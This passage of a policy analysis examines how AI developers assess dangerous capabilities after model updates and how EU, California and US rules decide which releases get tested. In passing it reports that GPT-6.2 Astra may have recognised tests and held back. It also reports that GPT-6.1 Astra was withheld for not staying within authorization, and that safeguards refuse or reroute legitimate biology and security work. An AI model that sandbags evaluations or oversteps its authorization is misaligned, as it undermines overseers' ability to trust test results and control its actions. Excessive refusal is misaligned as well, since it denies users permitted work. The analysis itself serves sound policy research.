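The Code leaves developers room for judgement when a result is near a threshold. Tiers must be measurable, but under Measure 3.4 developers may estimate risk in words, such as "moderate". The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the Code doesn't specify how sure a developer must be that a model is below a tier.

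### False alarms, rules and judgement

Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, which complicates the case for a strict burden of proof even when the danger is a biological weapon. OpenAI tested the system that checks GPT-5.3-Codex conversations for dangerous hacking requests on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model responses it flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous prompts and responses, though it warned that many false alarms can delay the detection of real attackers.

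Developers have placed broader restrictions on stronger models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear directly related to security. Fable 5's filters send biology questions to a weaker model, across a range that thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would make the filters more precise later.

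A developer can weigh the harm of missing a threshold against the harm of a false alarm with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the harm from missing it, and C the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is pL if the developer doesn't act and (1 − p)C if it does, so the developer should act when p is greater than C/(C + L). If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. The survey answer "below 50%" was so uninformative because it covers both people who think a developer should act and people who think it shouldn't.

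Expert judgement can help estimate p because experts can consider evidence that a test leaves out. For simplicity, we can assume that the model that solved nine of 20 tasks has a true success rate of either 40% or 60%, and that it is dangerous if the rate is 60%. Nine successes are 2.25 times as likely at 40% as at 60%. If both rates seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the model is dangerous is now 31%. If the trend in earlier models had suggested an 80% chance, it is now 64%. In both cases, if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act even though the score was below the threshold.

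A developer with a launch date can use judgement to explain away an inconvenient result. A mechanical rule prevents this, but a developer following one would also have accepted Mythos 5's 0.77 without asking why the score had fallen. Precaution has a drawback too, because once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether the model has really crossed it. Anthropic says it may analyse the question in less detail in such cases. That saves effort, but it may leave the developer knowing less about how close the model is to the next threshold.

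One compromise would be for the test score, including its margin, to set the minimum safeguards. The developer's experts could add more whenever they were worried, but to require less they would have to persuade someone who doesn't answer to the people running the launch. Calder could also make the extra safeguards provisional, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and remove them if a longer test showed that the model didn't need them.

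## When an updated model counts as a new one

Calder's July update gives Wren further training and a new computation tool but keeps the old name. Calder must assess Wren again if the update makes it a new model; otherwise, the spring results still apply. The more a standard adds to the cost of a full assessment, the more Calder gains by calling a release an update.

### What can change after the tests

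Further training is the most obvious change. Late training can help a model succeed at tool calls it previously failed, as may have happened with o1 before its release. Training after launch can do the same.

The other changes need not alter the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Calder can rewrite Wren's system prompt in a minute, and an instruction to assume that users are qualified biologists could make Wren answer questions it used to decline.

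New tools let a model act where it could previously only advise. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and each have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI described the agents as built on existing capabilities and covered them in an appendix to the system card it had published for Astra 26 days earlier.

A developer can also let a model spend more computing on each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much effort goes into a response. OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, so lower settings should fall within the range it tested. A year earlier, OpenAI offered a GPT-5 setting that used extra computing in parallel, but did not rerun its safety evaluations for that setting. It considered the results for the ordinary setting a strong proxy.

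Finally, a developer can weaken the safeguards, which gives more people access to what the model could already do. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for instance, approved users get fewer refusals from two GPT-6 models when doing authorised defensive security work. A developer can make some such changes by altering filters or access rules, without any training.

A rule based on training compute would miss most of this. Suppose the rule required a new assessment only when an update used more than a tenth of the original training compute. Wren's training took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the rule would ignore any update below 3 × 10^24. If the July training used 3 × 10^23, Calder could make nine more updates of that size, and all ten together still wouldn't exceed the limit. The rule wouldn't count the new tool at all. An inspector can check a compute rule against Calder's records, but the rule doesn't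 measure how dangerous an update makes the model.

### Same name, different model

Names are a worse guide, because the developer picks them. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had covered the previous versions four weeks earlier, and those stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Two models shared each name, and OpenAI told them apart by month. A rule that required testing only for new names would not have applied to the August versions, though OpenAI did test them.

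A new name can also exaggerate a change. When GPT-6 Sol replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in September, OpenAI found no clear improvement in its automated hacking tests. GPT-6 Sol was also far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, although both are numbered 6. On a test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra reached 31.5%.

OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking. GPT-6.2 Sol, released about two months later, met that threshold, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A regulator that exempted point releases, which change only the number after the dot, would have exempted a model that its own developer put in the highest category.

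### "Material" change under Measure 7.6

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for calling the risks acceptable. This test doesn't depend on the model's name or training compute. The examples of such changes include further post-training, additional tools and more compute per answer. A new system prompt and a weaker filter are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and weakening a filter would undermine any case that relied on it.

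Some of the examples involve no change to the model. Calder may have to reassess Wren if customers build it into new kinds of software, testing methods improve, or a rival's similar model is involved in a serious incident.

The deadline depends on why the update is needed. If a deliberate change to the model makes it necessary, Calder must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define as a number of days.

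The new assessment covers the same four steps as the original: identifying the risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they are not. Calder need not repeat the parts of its earlier work that are "still appropriate". This is sensible, but Calder decides which parts those are. If the July tool matters for hacking but not for biology, Calder can keep the spring biology results and spend its time on new hacking tests.

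Calder also decides whether a change is material. If it concludes in July that the update is minor, the Code doesn't require any outsider to agree before customers get it. Calder must be able to give the AI Office a record of its key decisions on request, and this decision presumably counts as one, but the AI Office has to know enough to ask for the record.

A developer must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment, which limits how long a mistake can last. It may skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed" since the last one. This exemption omits the word "materially", so even small changes that don't trigger an immediate update seem to require a report at the six-month point.

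The duty lapses, however, if the developer is less than a month away from releasing a more capable model. It may also lapse after that release, because the older model may no longer be among the developer's most capable, even if many people still use it. A company that releases new models often could therefore go a long time without a scheduled reassessment of a popular older model.

### Passing as "similarly safe or safer"

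Appendix 2 sets lighter requirements for a model that resembles one already accepted as safe. If Calder's updated Wren counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to biological weapons, Calder doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access after the release. If the status covers every identified risk, the six-monthly reports aren't required either. Calder's own staff must still evaluate the model, and Calder must explain in its report why the model qualifies.

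The model has to meet three conditions:

- Calder doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error".
- Calder knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

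The conditions on scenarios and known differences catch changes that a benchmark would miss. Wren's computation tool might not raise its score on written biology questions but still let a user screen thousands of protein designs. That would be a new scenario, so the updated model would fail the condition on scenarios even if its scores were low.

Nobody could apply the condition on scores literally, because chance will put the newer of two identical models ahead on about half of the benchmarks. Even if Calder allows enough tolerance that an identical model fails any one benchmark only 5% of the time, the model has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent benchmarks (1 − 0.95^10). The Code therefore lets developers disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that produce no material increase in the risk.

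OpenAI's September results show how much can depend on that allowance. OpenAI published them for its own framework and doesn't claim to have used Appendix 2. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol on four tests of advanced biology.

| Test | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well virus shells package DNA | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | GPT-6 Sol |
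| Predicting the function of a protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Screening for coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Modelling how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Both models scored well below the thresholds on three of the tests and somewhat below on the virus shells. But the newer model scored higher on two of the four, so the condition would exclude it if read literally. A developer would call a gain of 0.005 negligible and probably say the same of 0.033. Both claims may well be right, but the Code sets no number to check them against.

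The computing budget also affects the comparison. On ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and GPT-6 Sol scored 22.1%, but the older model used far more tokens. When the two used similar numbers of tokens, the newer model did better. If the condition is that an update must score no higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol would pass if OpenAI compared the models' best scores and fail if it compared them at equal budgets. The equal-budget comparison is relevant to hackers with little money, who can't afford as many tokens.

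The appendix requires a safety margin for measurement error, which ought to stop a developer from benefiting from a short, imprecise test that makes a real gain easier to describe as noise. One way to apply the margin is to count the largest gain that the data can't rule out. If two versions got the same average score on Calder's 40-question test, which has a standard deviation of 6 points per run, Calder would need about 50 runs of each to rule out a gain of more than 2 points with 95% confidence.

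### Five updates of two points

An allowance for small increases can become dangerous if a developer uses it repeatedly, even though using it once is harmless. Suppose Calder treats an increase of up to 2 points as minor, and one of its models scored 45% in its full assessment, 10 points below the level that calls for extra safeguards. If Calder then releases five updates that each add 2 points, the model reaches that level even though every update counted as minor.

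| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the original | Minor, compared with the previous version? | Minor, compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | — | — | — | — |
| Update 1 | 47% | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 49% | 2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Update 3 | 51% | 2 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Update 4 | 53% | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Update 5 | 55% | 2 | 10 | Yes | No |

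If Calder always compares updates with the original, the second one fails. If Calder compares each update with the one before, all five pass, and the last reaches the level for extra safeguards without a full assessment. This can happen without Calder planning it, because each decision looks reasonable to the person making it, who may have joined after the original assessment.

Appendix 2.1 appears to prevent such a chain, because a model newer than the Code can serve as a reference only after a full assessment. Update 1 passed by comparison and skipped the outside evaluation, so on the natural reading it hasn't had a full assessment, and Calder must compare Update 2 with the original model.

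Calder could dispute that reading by arguing that Update 1 completed everything the Code's testing rules required, since those rules include the exemption from outside evaluation. But the end of Appendix 2.2 says that if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. That wording implies that a model which used the exemption has not yet completed the full assessment. The AI Office could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

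The option to use a model from before the Code has a different weakness, because such a model needs no assessment under the Code if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption matters less each year, because new models soon outscore one from early 2025, but it could still help a developer of smaller models.

Measure 7.6 could also allow drift, because it doesn't specify what to compare an update with. Calder could decide for each of five updates that it doesn't materially undermine the case for safety. The better reading is that Calder has to compare every version with the measured 45%, because the case for safety rests on that figure, though the Code isn't explicit about this.

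The choice of earlier version used for comparison already affects whether an updated model looks better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new model did better than the August version on every test of disallowed content, but slightly worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health and emotional reliance. These tests measure behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, but readers given only one comparison would have missed that the result depended on the version chosen.

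A fixed reference also has to be retested. OpenAI warns that its scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because graders, questions and policies change. In September 2026 it corrected Astra's scores on a medical test after finding that it had set the test up wrongly. So Calder can't rely on the old 45% and has to keep the original version and run it again beside each update. OpenAI usually compares a new model with the latest version of each older one. This shows customers what they gain by switching, but a regulator relying on it would miss drift.

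### What OpenAI retested

The clearest record of retesting comes from OpenAI, which released several updates in the year from November 2025.

| Release | Dangerous capability tests | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Hacking and AI self-improvement, on near-final checkpoints and without published scores; none reported for biology | None |
| August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, 2026 | Biology, hacking and self-improvement | None |
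| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | The same three areas, but without the most advanced biology tests for Luna | None, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | The same three areas, with outside testers | Astra became the first released model rated High in self-improvement; Sol met the Critical threshold for hacking |

OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 mostly covers ordinary safety. OpenAI reran tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) and harmful images, and reported some slight regressions. The addendum has one paragraph on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High in biology, as it had GPT-5, and stated that the new models had no plausible chance of reaching High in the other two areas.

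Carrying over the biology rating was easier to defend than it may look. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High to have sufficient safeguards before release, and GPT-5.1 already had them, so only a Critical result would have changed anything. The addendum gives no scores that would let readers judge how far the model was from Critical.

GPT-5.1 was still below High in hacking, so a missed improvement could have left it without safeguards it needed. OpenAI did test for this, but it published the strong claim of "no plausible chance" without a number to support it. When OpenAI assessed the related GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it expected its models to reach High soon.

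By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more, and its decision about GPT-6 Luna is a good example of a justified shortcut. OpenAI skipped the most advanced biology tests because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four easier ones. Sol had taken the advanced tests and fallen short of the threshold on every one, so OpenAI was comparing Luna directly with a model that had actual results. A chain of comparisons would begin only if OpenAI cleared the next Luna by comparing it with this one. The shortcut assumes that a model worse at troubleshooting laboratory work is also worse at designing proteins, which the easier tests can't confirm.

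GPT-6.2 Astra is the best argument for retesting point releases. It crossed a threshold for AI self-improvement that no released OpenAI model had crossed before, even though its benchmark gains looked routine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on one of scientific work. OpenAI would have missed the threshold crossing if it had carried over the September rating, as it did for GPT-5.1 in biology.

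The testers disagreed about how much else had changed. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's High-level biology tests. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements in biology, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. In hacking, Irregular found no improvement, while AISI placed the model at the frontier. OpenAI could have cited its own scores to argue that the new model was about as safe in biology as the old one, and an opponent could have cited Sequitur's to dispute that.

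Different tests may measure different skills, which would explain much of this. thezvi suspects that the model also recognised some tests and held back. OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. This doesn't establish that it underperformed on purpose, but it weakens comparisons between versions, which assume equal effort from both. If a newer version recognises tests more often, an unchanged score could hide a gain in capability.

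An update can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at what the company called "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Measure 7.6 covers this kind of change because it refers to a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, but a retest limited to scores on hacking and biology questions would not cover it.

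There is no sign in OpenAI's record that it used the label "update" to avoid testing. Its reports on updates became fuller over the year, though its models were also getting closer to higher thresholds, which gave it more reason to test. One company's practice over four releases is weak evidence of what others do, or of what OpenAI would do if a standard made every full assessment much more expensive.

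### The cost of testing every update

Fully retesting the model after every update would keep drift from going untested, but it would be slow. If Calder updated Wren every month and each full assessment took 20 business days, testing would fill 240 of the roughly 250 business days a year. Every update would also wait about four weeks for release, including those that make Wren safer. When OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, it adjusted their refusals before release. If Calder found such a weakness after a launch, a compulsory month of testing would delay the fix and leave customers with the weaker version for longer.

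The alternative is to give every update a quick test and run the full assessment only on those that show a change. Suppose two of Calder's 12 yearly updates are material. The quick test flags material updates with the probability in the left-hand column, and flags 10% of the others by mistake.

| Chance of catching a material update | Full assessments per year | Business days of full testing | Material updates missed per year |
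|---|---|---|---|
| No quick test, full assessment every time | 12 | 240 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 56 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 40 | 1 |

A good quick test cuts the work by about three quarters and misses one material update in five years, while a poor one cuts the work even further because it flags fewer updates. Calder's managers would see the reduced work every month but might never learn of the misses, so a regulator has to ask how the developer knows its quick test works. Calder could check by running the test on old versions for which it already has full results.

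A full assessment every six months, regardless of the quick test's result, would add 40 days a year. A missed change would then go undiscovered for at most six months, and for three on average. The Code's six-monthly reports are close to this, apart from the exceptions for developers that keep releasing stronger models.

How much testing an update needs also depends on how close the model is to a threshold that would change its safeguards. A 2-point gain matters much more at 54% than at 30%. Calder could set a tight limit on gains when Wren's successor is near the threshold and a looser one when it is far below, as long as it measures the gain since the last full assessment.

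Developers and regulators could also agree on some changes in advance. The Code already requires a developer to describe in its report, at a high level, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. This description doesn't authorize any changes, but Calder could propose limits alongside it. Under its proposal, training on customer feedback could continue without a new assessment while the biology and hacking scores stay within 2 points of the spring results, and any new tool would require new tests of the risks it affects.

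Under those limits, the July training might have reached customers after a day of automated tests. The computation tool would have had to wait for new biology and hacking tests, even if the model's written answers hadn't changed.

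## Which releases are assessed at all

Calder's computation tool had to wait for new tests only because the rules already covered Wren. Every testing rule depends on an earlier decision about which models need a dangerous capability evaluation. Leaving a release out is harder to challenge than testing it with a poorly chosen checkpoint or scaffold, because there is no score to question and the public may never learn that anyone decided to leave it out.

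The earlier cost model shows why a stricter standard could make it more tempting to leave a release unassessed. Lowering a score by 12 points brought Calder 48 units of scrutiny with three choices open and 72 with two. Suppose declaring the model out of scope would bring 60 units, and avoiding the extra safeguards is worth 80 to Calder. With three choices open, Calder would lower the score, because 48 is less than 60. Once the standard closes one of those choices, Calder would declare the model out of scope instead, because 60 is less than 72, and there would be no result at all rather than a biased one.

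Developers and lawmakers use four main grounds for leaving a model out:

- it isn't at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the day
- its training used too little computing
- it is only a preview or an experiment
- nobody outside the company will use it

### GPT-4.1 and the frontier

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, although the company said the model outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides.

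CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI gave two further reasons when asked. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had revised that month. The new version focused on new or updated deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on safeguards already covered the risks. OpenAI also cited a 2023 blog post, where it had said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

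These two criteria can give opposite answers. The framework's criterion is how dangerous a model might be, while the blog post's is how it ranks against other models. Suppose the danger threshold on a biology test is 60%, and the industry's best model scores 58% one year and 75% the next. A new model that scores 65% is over the threshold in both years, but it is ahead of the frontier in the first and well behind it in the second. The word "overall" adds to the problem, because a model can be weaker than its rivals in general but better at virology.

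The framework's criterion is the better one, but a developer that hasn't tested a model must infer its chance of reaching a threshold from other evidence. OpenAI had such evidence for GPT-4.1. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published the same week that GPT-4.1 was released, placed both o3 and o4-mini below High in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. If o3 was more dangerous than GPT-4.1 in each area, GPT-4.1 was probably below High too. A published comparison of o3 and GPT-4.1 on a few automated tests would have made that argument easy to check.

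OpenAI later used almost the same words about GPT-5.1, but after running tests. A developer can therefore cite a "plausible chance" either as a conclusion from testing or as a reason not to test, and a scope rule should specify which it means.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but objected that OpenAI had backed off an earlier commitment without being clear about it. TechCrunch (2025) noted that no law required safety reports, but that OpenAI had made several commitments to governments. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CyberScoop that OpenAI was marketing GPT-4.1 as a successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model for businesses. He expected many companies to switch, so he thought the distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models made little sense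 in this case.

SplxAI ran its own tests, using a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules and more than 1,000 simulated conversations. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions didn't help, but writing new ones from scratch did, after four or five hours of work. This is decent evidence that a model can need new safety tests without being at the frontier. But the tests measured how well GPT-4.1 followed a company's rules, and they give no reason to think the model could help anyone make a weapon.

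About a month after GPT-4.1's launch, when the model reached ChatGPT, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The hub covered topics such as harmful content and jailbreaks, so it didn't provide the missing information on dangerous capabilities.

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its own rule for which releases to assess and applied it to a new model in the same month. This is a clear case of discretion, but not of displacement. No outside standard had fixed OpenAI's tests at that point, so the company had not lost any choices that it needed to make up for.

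### Previews and internal models

A developer can also say that a release is too provisional for a full report. OpenAI has been inconsistent about this. It called GPT-4.5 a "research preview", but the *GPT-4.5 System Card* still reported extensive safety evaluations before release. The GPT-5.6 preview also had a system card. But TechCrunch noted that OpenAI launched deep research, its tool for long web investigations, weeks before publishing a system card for it. TechCrunch also named Google among the companies that had been slow to publish safety reports.

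A preview can justify a lighter assessment, depending on who gets the model and whether the developer can take it back. If Calder gives a model to 50 vetted hospitals for a month, keeps the weights and watches how they use it, the likely harm is small and Calder may learn things that no test would reveal. If it makes the same model publicly available on its website and calls it experimental, attackers get the same access they would have after a full launch. The EU's AI Act sensibly covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so calling a model a "preview" wouldn't by itself take it out of scope.

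Models that only a developer's staff use are harder to cover, because most rules apply when a model is released. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. California's reporting duty for internal use is an exception, but it applies only to some developers.

### Compute and revenue

Laws need a criterion that officials can check, and both the EU and California chose training compute. California and Illinois also consider the developer's revenue. The table shows how different rules would treat Wren, which Calder trained with 3 × 10^25 operations.

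| Rule | What brings a model into scope | Who decides | Does it cover Wren? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Mostly arithmetic | Yes |
| California's main duties | More than 10^26 operations and a developer with revenue above $500 million | Arithmetic | No |
| A rule like OpenAI's of April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold | The developer | If Calder thinks so |
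| US framework of 2026 | Designation as a "covered frontier model" | The government | Before release, only if Calder offers it |

Using a training compute threshold to decide which models are assessed has several advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and the threshold exempts thousands of small models that pose no serious danger. It is also much harder to interpret in the developer's favor than a phrase like "not a frontier model".

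A model trained with more compute isn't always more dangerous. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. OpenAI reported no significant increase in risk from GPT-4.5 over its existing models, but it treated GPT-5 as High in biology. A law with a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the model that needed stricter safeguards. Epoch's finding doesn't put GPT-5 below either of the existing legal thresholds.

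A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and would drop below the EU's threshold in a little over two years. Many more developers could by then produce the same ability, and neither compute rule would cover it.

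The laws allow for some of this. California counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities are comparable, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Coverage in the EU therefore depends partly on judgement, but the Commission makes that judgement, not the developer.

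A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and face only California's lighter duties. The threshold also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $200 million to $2 billion stays outside the main duties for the whole year in which it grows. The argument for a revenue threshold is that the same paperwork burdens a company with 30 employees far more than one with 3,000.

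### Washington's voluntary review

The United States tried a different arrangement in 2026, in which developers decide whether their models undergo a test that the government controls. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

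Some officials had wanted the review to be compulsory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House, with keeping it voluntary and shortening the window to 30 days. He also secured agreement that it should apply only to advanced models. Sacks has said that the order is meant for step-changes in capability and not for "incremental version numbers". This distinction would be reasonable if the government measured the change in capability, but a version number doesn't show how large that change is. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had an incremental version number but was rated High in self-improvement.

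A classified benchmark is less likely to leak into training data, and a developer can't swap it for an easier test. But the order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology and ordinary at hacking might never qualify. The NSA also can't test an unreleased model unless its developer shares it. Representative Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

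The administration finished the detailed framework at the end of July and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which reduces the problem of outdated checkpoints. During the review, the developer's staff would have limited access to the model, and the developer would have to log who used it.

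The limit on staff access is a useful precaution against accidents inside the company. It also gives developers a reason to avoid assessment, since engineers who rely on a new model for their daily work could lose access to it for a month.

### Who would volunteer

A voluntary review can attract the developers who least need one. Suppose ten developers each have a covered model, and a serious finding would delay a release by 60 days. From what they know of their own models, five developers put the chance of such a finding at 5% and the other five put it at 40%. Each would accept an expected delay of up to 10 days to get the government's approval. The last column adds a risk of official displeasure for staying out, which developers consider as bad as another 20 days of delay.

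| Developers | Expected delay from a review | Submit for the approval alone? | Submit under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a 5% chance of a serious finding | 3 days | Yes | Yes |
| Five with a 40% chance | 24 days | No | Yes |

Without pressure, the government sees half the models but only about 11% of the serious problems (0.25 of an expected 2.25), while with pressure it sees all of them.

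Developers had reason to feel pressure that summer, and that pressure might well lead a company to volunteer for assessment. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The office lifted the controls on 30 June. That account comes from a nonprofit that is suing the government, but it cites contemporary news reports. Also in June, OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview to trusted partners at the government's request.

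Officials can use this kind of pressure to fill the gaps in a voluntary scheme, but nobody can predict when they will. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A published rule requiring developers to submit a defined group of models would increase their legal obligations but leave them less uncertain about what to submit.

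### A framework that outsiders can't read

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework.

On 30 October, the government refused to release its records on the AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter, which withholds 30 records totalling 60 pages on grounds that include national security and commercial confidentiality. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September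 agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

The list of withheld records describes the framework as seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records on the list, mostly emails to AI companies, name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. These are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already approving partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

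Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, but there is much less reason to hide the scope rule. Outsiders who don't know which models the framework covers, or which companies take part, can't tell whether a model passed the review or was never submitted. Smaller developers don't know whether they are expected to submit anything. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

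The framework's most surprising omission is open-weight models, and it says that nothing in it should restrict them once released. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, including those of Alibaba and DeepSeek. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies anyway, but the exemption also covers American developers that publish their weights. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, so the case for assessing it early is stronger than for a closed model. Developers of open models may not welcome the exemption, because customers might prefer a rival that can call its model government-approved.

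### Covering more releases without testing everything

A wider scope would catch more dangerous models, but testers would spend time on harmless ones. OpenAI alone released at least seven new or updated models between August and November 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Half of CAISSI's budget would pay for full assessments of ten models a year from the whole industry, assuming each assessment costs $500,000.

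Developers face the same trade-off, because a biologist who spends a week confirming that a small translation model can't design a virus has less time to test a model that might. A scope rule that ignored this would lead to many superficial assessments and probably some resentment of the assessment process.

Rules could cover nearly every release without requiring a full assessment of each one. They could require a developer that leaves a model out to publish its reason, name the most similar model it has fully tested, and give both models' scores on a few automated tests. The hacking tests would be cheap. At the earlier estimate of about $3,550 for a run through AISI's short tasks, OpenAI could have screened all seven of its models for $25,000 or somewhat more. A surprising score would trigger a full assessment, whatever the developer called the release.

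For GPT-4.1, this would have meant a page or two comparing it with o3. If OpenAI was right about the model, the comparison would have shown it, and the critics could have argued about specific numbers.

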